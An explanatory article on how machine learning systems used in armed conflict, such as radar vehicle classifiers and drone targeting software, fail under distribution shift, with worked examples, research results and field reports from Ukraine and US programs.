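# Unpredictable behaviour of machine learning systems under distribution shift in armed conflict

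## What is distribution shift, and why is there so much of it in war?

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a machine learning system was trained on and those it encounters in use. It matters because the system learns its behaviour from training examples. Tests measure how well it handles inputs like those examples and give little information about how it will handle others. Engineers also face this problem in medicine and self-driving cars. In war, where an error may kill someone, distribution shift is more common than in most fields because nobody can collect data from a war that has not begun.

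Armed forces already use machine learning systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 uncrewed or AI-centred military systems, 14 of which were deployed by 2024. The list ranges from drones that crash into their targets to software that helps commanders plan.

### Where a test score comes from

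Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, but a machine learning system gets its rule from a training procedure. Suppose an army wants software that sorts the vehicles in drone images into military and civilian. Its engineers collect thousands of images, and people label each vehicle. The engineers then set up a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. The function takes the brightness of every pixel and gives a score for each class. The parameters start out random, so the first scores are useless. For each batch of images, the training procedure measures how far the scores are from the labels and adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the gap. After many thousands of steps, the model sorts most of the training images correctly. Nobody chose the rule it applies, which may use any pattern in the images that helped to shrink the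 gap. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls such decision rules "emergent" and contrasts them with the rules of older, programmed weapons.

To test the rule, the engineers run the finished model on 1,000 labelled images that they held back from training. If it gets 950 right, its test accuracy is 95%. They can then say with 95% confidence that its accuracy on further images of the same kind is within about 1.4 percentage points of that figure.

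Data are "of the same kind" if they come from the same probability distribution. Let x be an input (an image), y the correct answer (military or civilian), and p(x, y) the probability of meeting that pair in testing. The test score estimates the model's average accuracy under p. If the pairs on the battlefield come from a different distribution q, the score does not estimate the model's accuracy there. A bigger test set drawn from p does not help, because it only makes the estimate of accuracy under p more precise. Developers often assume that training, test and operational data all share one distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses the usual name for this, the "closed-world assumption".

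Accuracy can also be higher under q. A model fitted to hazy images may well do better in clear air. But engineers cannot tell from the test result whether accuracy will rise or fall, or by how much, and the drop can be very large. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), a radar vehicle classifier's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the scenes it was trained on to 22.8% on new ones.

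### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to split p(x, y) into factors. The first is p(x) times p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given that input. The second is p(y) times p(x|y), where p(y) is how often each class occurs and p(x|y) describes how members of that class look. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

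In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A military example comes from MSTAR, a widely used collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes one of its harder tests, in which the training images come from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and the test images from radars at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Changing the angle alters a tank's radar echo, but the correct label is still "tank".

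In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not, so the classes become more or less frequent while each class looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis. When a disease spreads, more patients have it, but its symptoms stay the same. A military example is moving a detector from a front line full of armoured vehicles to a town where nearly all the traffic is civilian.

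Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same, so the same input now has a different correct answer. If an army captures enemy tanks and puts them into service, the tanks look the same as before, but the correct answer changes from hostile to friendly. A sharper camera would not help, because the image does not show which side is using the tanks.

A vehicle type that is missing from the training data doesn't fit these definitions well. Hodge and colleagues use a new class like this to illustrate label shift, but their formula requires p(x|y) to stay the same, and a class with no training examples has no earlier p(x|y) to preserve. In practice, an ordinary classifier trained to recognise ten vehicle types will label an eleventh type as one of those ten.

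### How label shift ruins a good detector

Label shift sounds like the mildest of these changes, since nothing looks any different. A worked example shows how much damage it can do. Take a detector that finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones, and suppose that both rates hold everywhere. Let s be the military share of all vehicles. The share of alarms that are right is then

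0.90s / (0.90s + 0.05(1 − s)).

For every 1,000 vehicles that pass, the results are as follows.

| Military share of vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right | All vehicles sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% | 94.9% |

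A soldier who acts on this detector's alarms is right about 19 times in 20 on the front line but wrong nearly three times in four in the town. Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, is still higher in the town, because civilian vehicles are easier for this detector to classify and make up a larger share of the vehicles there. An army that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the detector had improved, even though its alarms had become less trustworthy.

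Engineers can correct for pure label shift without labelling any new images. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new class frequencies from the model's outputs. With two classes, if s is the share of vehicles in the class the detector looks for, the detector flags a fraction a = 0.90s + 0.05(1 − s) of all vehicles, so s = (a − 0.05) / 0.85. In the town, the detector flags 67 vehicles in 1,000, which gives s = 2%, the true figure.

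The correction works only while each class looks the same as before. Suppose the town's rooftops and market stalls also confuse the detector, so that it flags 10% of civilian vehicles instead of 5%. It now raises 116 alarms per 1,000 vehicles, of which 18, or about 16%, are right. An analyst who still trusted the old rates would put the military share at almost 8% and conclude that 60% of the alarms were right. This is the case to worry about in war, because a change of place usually alters both the mix of vehicles and their surroundings.

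### Why war supplies so much shift

Terrain, weather and season are the obvious causes of distribution shift. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images. A model fitted to images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different. Varied training data only partly solves the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that is trained on data from many kinds of terrain but field-tested only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment then fits the system more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics even though its training data included tropical images.

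Sensors change too. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that begin to blur, mountings that wear and vibrate, and a software module that reports a temperature in Celsius to a system built for Fahrenheit. These problems occur in peacetime, but in war equipment is also exposed to blast and dust. A unit that replaces a broken camera with a different one from stores changes p(x), even if nobody thinks of the repair as a change to the AI.

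The objects a system has to recognise also change. Armies at war bring in new vehicle models, and crews add armour and netting in the field. MSTAR includes a test on different versions of the same vehicles, because a new version can make one type harder to tell from another.

Changes in civilian habits may be the easiest cause to overlook. Probasco and colleagues recall that in 2020, models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail because the pandemic had changed how people lived. A war disrupts daily life at least as much. People drive at night, travel in convoys and crowd into buildings that used to stand empty. If a model has learned to associate a column of vehicles before dawn with troop movements, families leaving a town will fit the pattern. Columns before dawn have become more common, which changes p(x), and a larger share of them are civilian,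 which changes p(y|x).

The shortage of combat data also creates a gap between training and use before any fighting starts. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that data about combat is limited and that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces. Their data on the enemy is skewed by deception and by where the sensors were. An army can photograph its own tanks from every side in every season, but seldom the enemy's. So the training data comes from exercises, test ranges, old conflicts and whatever intelligence services could get, rather than from the war in which the system will be used.

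Fresh data helps with distribution shift but doesn't fully solve it. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied the problem for the US Air Force in two cybersecurity tasks: detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. They recommend estimating how fast a dataset goes out of date and using that to set a "shelf life", after which the system needs complete retraining. They also found that when only recent data is useful, there is less data to train on, which limits performance. An enemy who adapts to the system shortens the shelf life further.

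Some military AI errors are unrelated to distribution shift, such as when a commander misreads a correct output. Kuntz, in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, traces such errors to flaws in the training data, the algorithm itself, or the user's reading of the result.

### Known unknowns

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that even careful testing cannot find every failure in advance, and calls failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". To work as intended, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. Conflict makes each of these requirements harder to meet. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false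 data, and a mismatch between development and deployment. Testing covers only a finite sample of conditions, but the battlefield will always present conditions outside that sample, and some of them will make the system fail.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that failures happen, not how often. Even a system that fails once in ten million uses fails inevitably. In a statement that UNIDIR (2021) issued with the report, Holland Michel granted that all complex weapons fail but held that autonomous ones are unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is probably too strong, since large conventional programs also have bugs that no test found. But learned systems do differ in that no engineer can read through the rule and look for the mistake, as one can, at least in principle, with written code.

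Spazian and colleagues say this argument leads to a legal paradox. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a harm that nobody could specifically have foreseen, yet everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that general knowledge may itself be a reason to expect harm. They think limited autonomy, for specific tasks under specific conditions, could be feasible and lawful, but a system that carries out every step of a mission alone is very probably neither.

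### What "unpredictable" can mean

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, asked what it means for a military AI system to be predictable. "Predictable" has at least three meanings, and people who argue about autonomous weapons often switch between them.

Under distribution shift, a system's error rate in use may be unknown, because it differs from the rate measured on the test population. In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) lists this among the difficulties, writing that AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) rejected the idea of estimating the rate from a fair sample of future missions, because nobody is likely to know the distribution from which to draw the sample.

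Holland Michel's concern is that the inputs on which a system will fail may be unknown, even when its error rate is known. An arms manufacturer may know quite well what share of its shells will not explode without knowing which ones. Conversely, engineers may know that a camera is useless in fog but not how many foggy days the campaign will have. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* shows why the difference matters to soldiers. If tests reveal that a targeting camera confuses trees with civilians, its users can watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, its users have no reason to doubt the reading until after the shooting.

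Finally, people may not know what action will result. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define a system's predictability by how well people can tell beforehand what it will do. Their definition covers correct behaviour as well as errors, because a system can work as designed and still do something nobody foresaw or wanted. The more things a system can do, the more ways it can surprise people. A detector that sorts vehicles into two classes can be wrong about a given vehicle in only one way. A drone that chooses its own route may circle, turn back or fly on towards something else when it loses sight of its target. Even an operator who is certain that fog will blind the drone does not know which of these it will do.

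## Why does a system that tested well fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Neither training nor testing checks how a model reaches its answers, so a model can score well by relying on features that will be missing or misleading in a war. It can also score well while its behaviour on new kinds of input depends on chance, and it may give wrong answers on those inputs with high confidence.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the designers meant the system to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better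 than guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to go by location. The training data did not rule this out, since shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answer.

Real datasets contain many such features. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but much worse on X-rays from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. A held-out test set from the same hospitals cannot expose this kind of shortcut, because its scans show the same tokens.

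Researchers sometimes call the problem the "tank legend", after an old and probably untrue story about a network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A documented case involves radar images of vehicles.

### How much of a radar score comes from the vehicle?

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves, so it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR vehicle classifiers mainly on MSTAR, a dataset of ten military vehicle types on which modern networks score about 99%. Most of MSTAR's public images come from a single grassy location, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on SAR target recognition still rely on it. Liu's team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the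 ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR, with 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Mousa Shaya measured how accurately a network could identify the vehicles in each dataset when they were blanked out of the images. Shaya trained separate copies of one network on different versions of the images: the whole image, only the background with a blank square in place of the vehicle, and only the contents of that square. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so its size revealed nothing about which vehicle it was. Its position revealed little. On ATRNet-STAR, a network given only the position scored 5.2%, against 2.5% for guessing. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

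| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, all scenes mixed in training and testing | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, the two training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

When the vehicle was removed from each MSTAR image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, the network still classified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The ground in the images must therefore differ between vehicle types, and in the same way in the training and test sets.

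This result alone does not prove that a network trained on whole images uses the ground, since the vehicle by itself is enough for a high score. The test on new scenes gives better evidence. Networks trained on images from sandstone and bare soil had to classify vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland, and their accuracy on whole images fell to 22.8%. Hiding the background raised it to 30.8%, so the background was causing errors on the new scenes.

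The background explains only part of the failure. The score of the network given only vehicles also fell on new scenes, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of that loss may come from the ground, because a typical vehicle's bounding box fills only about a third of the square. The experiments do not show what caused the rest.

A foundation model, which learns from a large general collection of data before engineers adapt it to a task, does not necessarily rely less on the background. Shaya compared the first network, which had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, with SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With whole images, the two did equally well on MSTAR and nearly equally well on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher, so it was better at using the background. On new scenes, it scored only 16.8%.

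The ranking on new scenes may not mean much, since SARATR-X scores slightly higher than the same rival in the dataset's official results, at 19.5% against 16.5%. Neither model comes close to solving the problem in either set of results. Shaya suggests that pretraining on radar images teaches a model the texture of terrain, which helps within one collection and hurts outside it, but nobody has tested that explanation yet.

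### New viewing angles and missing vehicles

A radar image also changes with the depression angle, or how steeply the radar points down. Shaya trained networks on some of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested them on the others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Networks trained on one angle mostly scored above 80% accuracy at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% at angles 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

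Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. For a test angle 15 degrees away, networks with one, two and three training angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Adding an angle far from the test angle could hurt, because it used images that would have been more useful at a closer angle. Extra angles might help with many more images, but these experiments did not test this. An experimental US Air Force missile classifier also failed when the viewing angle changed.

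An army is more likely to have a good image library with a few gaps, such as a new enemy vehicle it has photographed from only one angle, than to lack an angle for every vehicle. Shaya imitated this by training networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and the other 10 types at only the first. The networks then had to classify vehicles at the second angle.

| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 have them | Images of missing types labelled as one of the 30 |
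|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Filling most of the library made the networks worse at recognising the vehicles still missing from it. At the widest gap, they labelled nearly nine in ten images of missing vehicles as vehicles in the library, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the networks using the look of the steeper angle as a shortcut. Only the 30 library types appeared at that angle in training, so the networks learned to treat any image with that look as one of those types.

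Users could easily miss the problem, because accuracy on the library vehicles at the same angle was still 69%. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications, although the published results give only label counts, not confidence scores. The failure is at least partly foreseeable because operators know the radar's angle. Software could compare it with the library's angles for each vehicle and send the image to a human analyst when the gap is large.

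### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so a shortcut in the data cannot fully explain their failures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute the difference to underspecification, in which many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently on other data. Training returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

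Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, and a forecaster can estimate only that rate from the early data. Suppose it is 0.1 per day. Then β = 0.2 with D = 10 fits the early data perfectly, and so does β = 0.6 with D = 2. But the first pair leads to a peak at which about 15% of the population is infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 1.5%. The forecaster could not determine which pair is right, however much testing they did on early data.

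D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other random choices in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary images were nearly useless for identifying which copies did best on the pixelated ones.

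Models with similar average scores can also make different mistakes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies all scored close to 26%, but any two of them gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% on ImageNet images of the same classes.

Larger models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A bigger network, pretrained on 300 million images, had an average accuracy of 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, and pairs of copies disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet images. D'Amour's team also tested ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, meaning that their confidence scores matched their accuracy about equally well, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type.

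The test results an army uses to approve software apply only to the set of parameters tested, not to other versions trained the same way. If a contractor retrains a detector with the same code and data, the new version may match the old one's test score but behave differently from it when a unit fits a new camera.

### Confidence far from the training data

The usual way of computing a model's confidence does not guarantee that confidence will drop when an input is unfamiliar. If it did, wrong answers would do less harm, because an operator could ignore the doubtful ones.

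A two-class model computes a score s and converts it into a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 gives 50%. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with no bias term, s is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose an image has a score of 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. If every pixel value doubles, the score doubles to 4 and the confidence rises to 98%, even though the brighter image contains no new evidence about what the object is.

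Most modern image networks are not linear, but many behave as if they were when the input is extreme enough. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a single linear formula, plus a constant, in each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward in a straight line until it enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the score of one class almost always grows faster than the others, so the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%.

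The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a maximum. Many systems, including Shaya's, also adjust the contrast of every image first, which prevents the simple doubling described above. But Hein and colleagues found high confidence on valid images too. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95% on ordinary test images. It was still 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on pictures of random noise, even though none of the ten answers could be right for either.

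Rescaling the confidence scores after training does not prevent overconfidence far from the training data, because a large enough input still pushes the scores towards 100%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class to the network stops confidence in the original classes from approaching 100% on inputs very far from that data. The proof does not cover inputs closer to the data, so a slightly unfamiliar vehicle may still get a confident wrong label. This is one reason engineers also build separate methods for detecting novel inputs.

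### What can theory promise?

Ideally, engineers could work out in advance how bad the errors might get. The classic result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution met in use the target, T, which has nothing to do with military targets. For a model h from some class of possible models, they prove that

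ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the model's error rate in use. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error rate on the training distribution, which an ordinary test estimates well.

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how much the two distributions differ in their effect on models of this class. Any two models disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of models in the class. Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, with higher accuracy indicating a larger divergence.

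The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any one model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both source and target, so training on source data alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest joint error. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

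The bound is correct but often too loose to be useful. Suppose some pair of models in the class agrees on every source image and disagrees on every target image. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100% and rules nothing out. A flexible class of models can easily contain such a pair when the source and target images look different. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, add that the bound has to cover every model in the class, including many that no training procedure would return.

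λ causes trouble as well. Nobody can compute it without labelled data from the target, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that it makes the bound "very conservative and loose in many cases". Shaya's results show how much these two terms may have to cover. The error rate was 3.2% on the training scenes and 77.2% on new ones. Ben-David's theorem is about two classes, but the same argument works for 40, so half the divergence plus λ must have come to at least 74 percentage points. The test score told the engineers almost nothing about the total.

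Rosenfeld and Garg get a tighter bound by considering one model at a time. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and to disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target data. If this training produces little disagreement on the target data, the first model's error rate probably has not risen much. They tested this on 11 image datasets. When they excluded training methods that they expected to cause trouble, the bound held for 99% of the shifts, while four earlier methods underestimated the error for at least 70% of them. The bound was also cautious, differing from the true error rate by 15 percentage points on average.

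Rosenfeld and Garg's method assumes that the model's predictions differ from the correct labels no more than they differ from the critic's predictions. They defend this partly by arguing that nobody chooses the new conditions to defeat the model, which is hard to assume of an enemy.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula used to train the critic can fail to produce the strongest one, even with unlimited data. A weak critic makes the bound too optimistic. The paper's replacement formula produced a stronger critic in almost 80% of the cases tested. Even with a perfect critic, the method needs images from the place of use, which an army may not have in advance.

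### Networks that fall back on a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often moved towards the same constant answer. That answer was close to the best guess a network could make without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, this guess is the class frequencies in the training data. If 70% of the training vehicles were military, the output for a very unfamiliar image would move towards a 70% probability of "military".

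Kang's team saw this pattern on eight datasets of images and text, with several kinds of network. They attribute it to the later layers of a trained network, which respond strongly only to a few patterns that were useful in training. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the network's built-in constants, which give something close to the single answer that would have the lowest error if the input were ignored.

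The apparent conflict with Hein and colleagues arises because the two groups studied different inputs. Hein's theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, while Kang's experiments used blurred, noisy, rotated or redrawn images whose pixel values stayed in the normal range. Hein's own measurements fit both accounts. Confidence fell on house numbers from 95% to 80%, the direction Kang and colleagues would predict, but it stayed far above the 10% that a constant guess among ten equally common classes would have.

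Failure is therefore most predictable when the input is very unfamiliar and contains little that matches the patterns the network learned. Kang's team also found exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make the model err, produced stronger signals than normal images and moved the output away from the constant guess. One kind of speckled noise had the same effect on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The more speckle the researchers added, the older the network's estimates became, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. The same network did revert to a constant guess on blurred photographs. Kang's team could not say in general which shifts would have which effect.

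A predictable constant guess is safe only if it leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a model could either name one of ten classes or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. They trained one network to predict the reward for each option. Naming a class at random earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so this network's constant guess was −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, it abstained more often. A standard classifier did about as well on familiar images but almost never abstained on unfamiliar ones, because nothing in its training encouraged abstaining.

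The effect of a classifier drifting towards "70% military" also depends on the software around it. If the software requires 95% confidence before it flags a target, it will flag nothing when the classifier reverts to this constant guess. If the software simply takes the more likely class, it will label every sufficiently strange object as military. Both failures are predictable, but only the first protects civilians. Abstaining is not always safer, however, since an air-defence system that holds its fire may let a missile through.

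## How has learned target recognition performed on real battlefields?

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which an experimental target recognition program lost accuracy, similar to the drop Shaya measured when a radar's viewing angle changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well at first on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its stated confidence was 90%.

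An operator who believed that confidence would expect 10 errors in every 100 identifications but get 75. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. His account doesn't show which change caused the errors, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together. He also gave no sample size, so the 25% accuracy figure is a rough illustration rather than a measurement to compare with Shaya's.

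More varied images might have helped, but an air force cannot photograph enemy missiles from every side, and an army has the same problem with enemy tanks.

The other well-known American figures concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to speed up the search for targets in drone and satellite imagery. In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven's accuracy. According to a March 2026 summary of the data in Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

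No newer figures appear to be public, and Air Force Times was still citing these two years later. Maven's current software may well be better. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the article does not give the analysts' accuracy in bad weather, which is presumably lower too.

An overall accuracy figure like 60% depends on how many of the test images showed bad weather. If a fifth of them did, and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 67.5% of the others right. In a winter campaign where half the images showed bad weather, its overall accuracy would then fall to about 49% with no change in the software.

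### Steering to a target that a person has chosen

Drone use in Ukraine has provided far more experience than these tests. Some reports describe AI that multiplies the number of successful strikes, while others describe software that misses most targets or mistakes puddles for vehicles. These reports seem to contradict each other mostly because they cover different tasks. Terminal guidance steers a drone to a target that a person has usually already chosen, while automatic target recognition has to find the target.

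The most impressive figures are for guidance. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukrainians use "last-mile navigation" to mean guidance that takes over once the drone is within visual range and the operator has confirmed the target.

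Many manual strikes fail because of problems with the radio link rather than with recognising the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut the link within 200–300 metres, just as the drone makes its final approach. Hills and buildings also block the signal. CSIS also mentions delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Onboard software needs no radio link and has no such delay.

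CSIS watched a demonstration of one such system, a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around it. One algorithm then followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

Tracking the truck is much easier than finding it. Once the pilot has marked it, the software has an image of that truck from a fraction of a second earlier, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. It has to find the most similar part of the next frame, and it can search near the truck's last position. It therefore depends less on whether the training data contained trucks of this type. The pilot has also already decided whether the truck belongs to the enemy, which an image may not show.

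A detector has to compare every part of the scene with classes it learned from other images, and most of the scene is empty ground. If it checks 1,000 patches of ground for each vehicle present and wrongly flags 1% of the empty ones, it will raise about ten false alarms per vehicle. It may also miss the vehicle itself, because branches and netting make it look less like the training images.

The 70–80% figure still calls for some caution because it comes from a study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, not from a trial in which matched crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. CSIS says users expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", so a drone that strikes a tank somewhere other than its weakest point may count as a success. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed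 only 10–15% of the time, but that very skilled pilots reach 30–50%. For a pilot already at 50%, a rise to 70% would be a much smaller gain.

In 2026, Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* reported a similar figure, that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target. This figure comes from the company that sells the module, and it too applies after a human has selected the target.

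Other field reports are less positive. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years. In May 2025 he called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on the small drones used at the front, which had trouble following moving targets. Guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it.

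A target lock can also fail after a person has chosen the right target. Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The video doesn't show why. The tracker may have drifted from the vehicle to something similar-looking beside it. If so, even the easier task of tracking a target that a person has already chosen becomes hard in a cluttered scene.

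### Finding the target

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and operates semi-autonomous drones. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because the targets are still camouflaged. He thought it suited large offensives, where vehicles move in the open.

He gave this figure in an interview and did not say how the company counted the targets its software missed. But manufacturers have little reason to understate their products' performance, so his unflattering figure deserves more trust than a flattering one would.

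It is also compatible with the CSIS figures. Suppose automatic targeting finds half the targets and guidance then hits 80% of those. A drone that used both would hit 40% of the targets present, compared with 80% if a person found them all. The two rates come from different drones, so this is not an estimate for any real system, but it shows how a weapon can combine good guidance with poor recognition.

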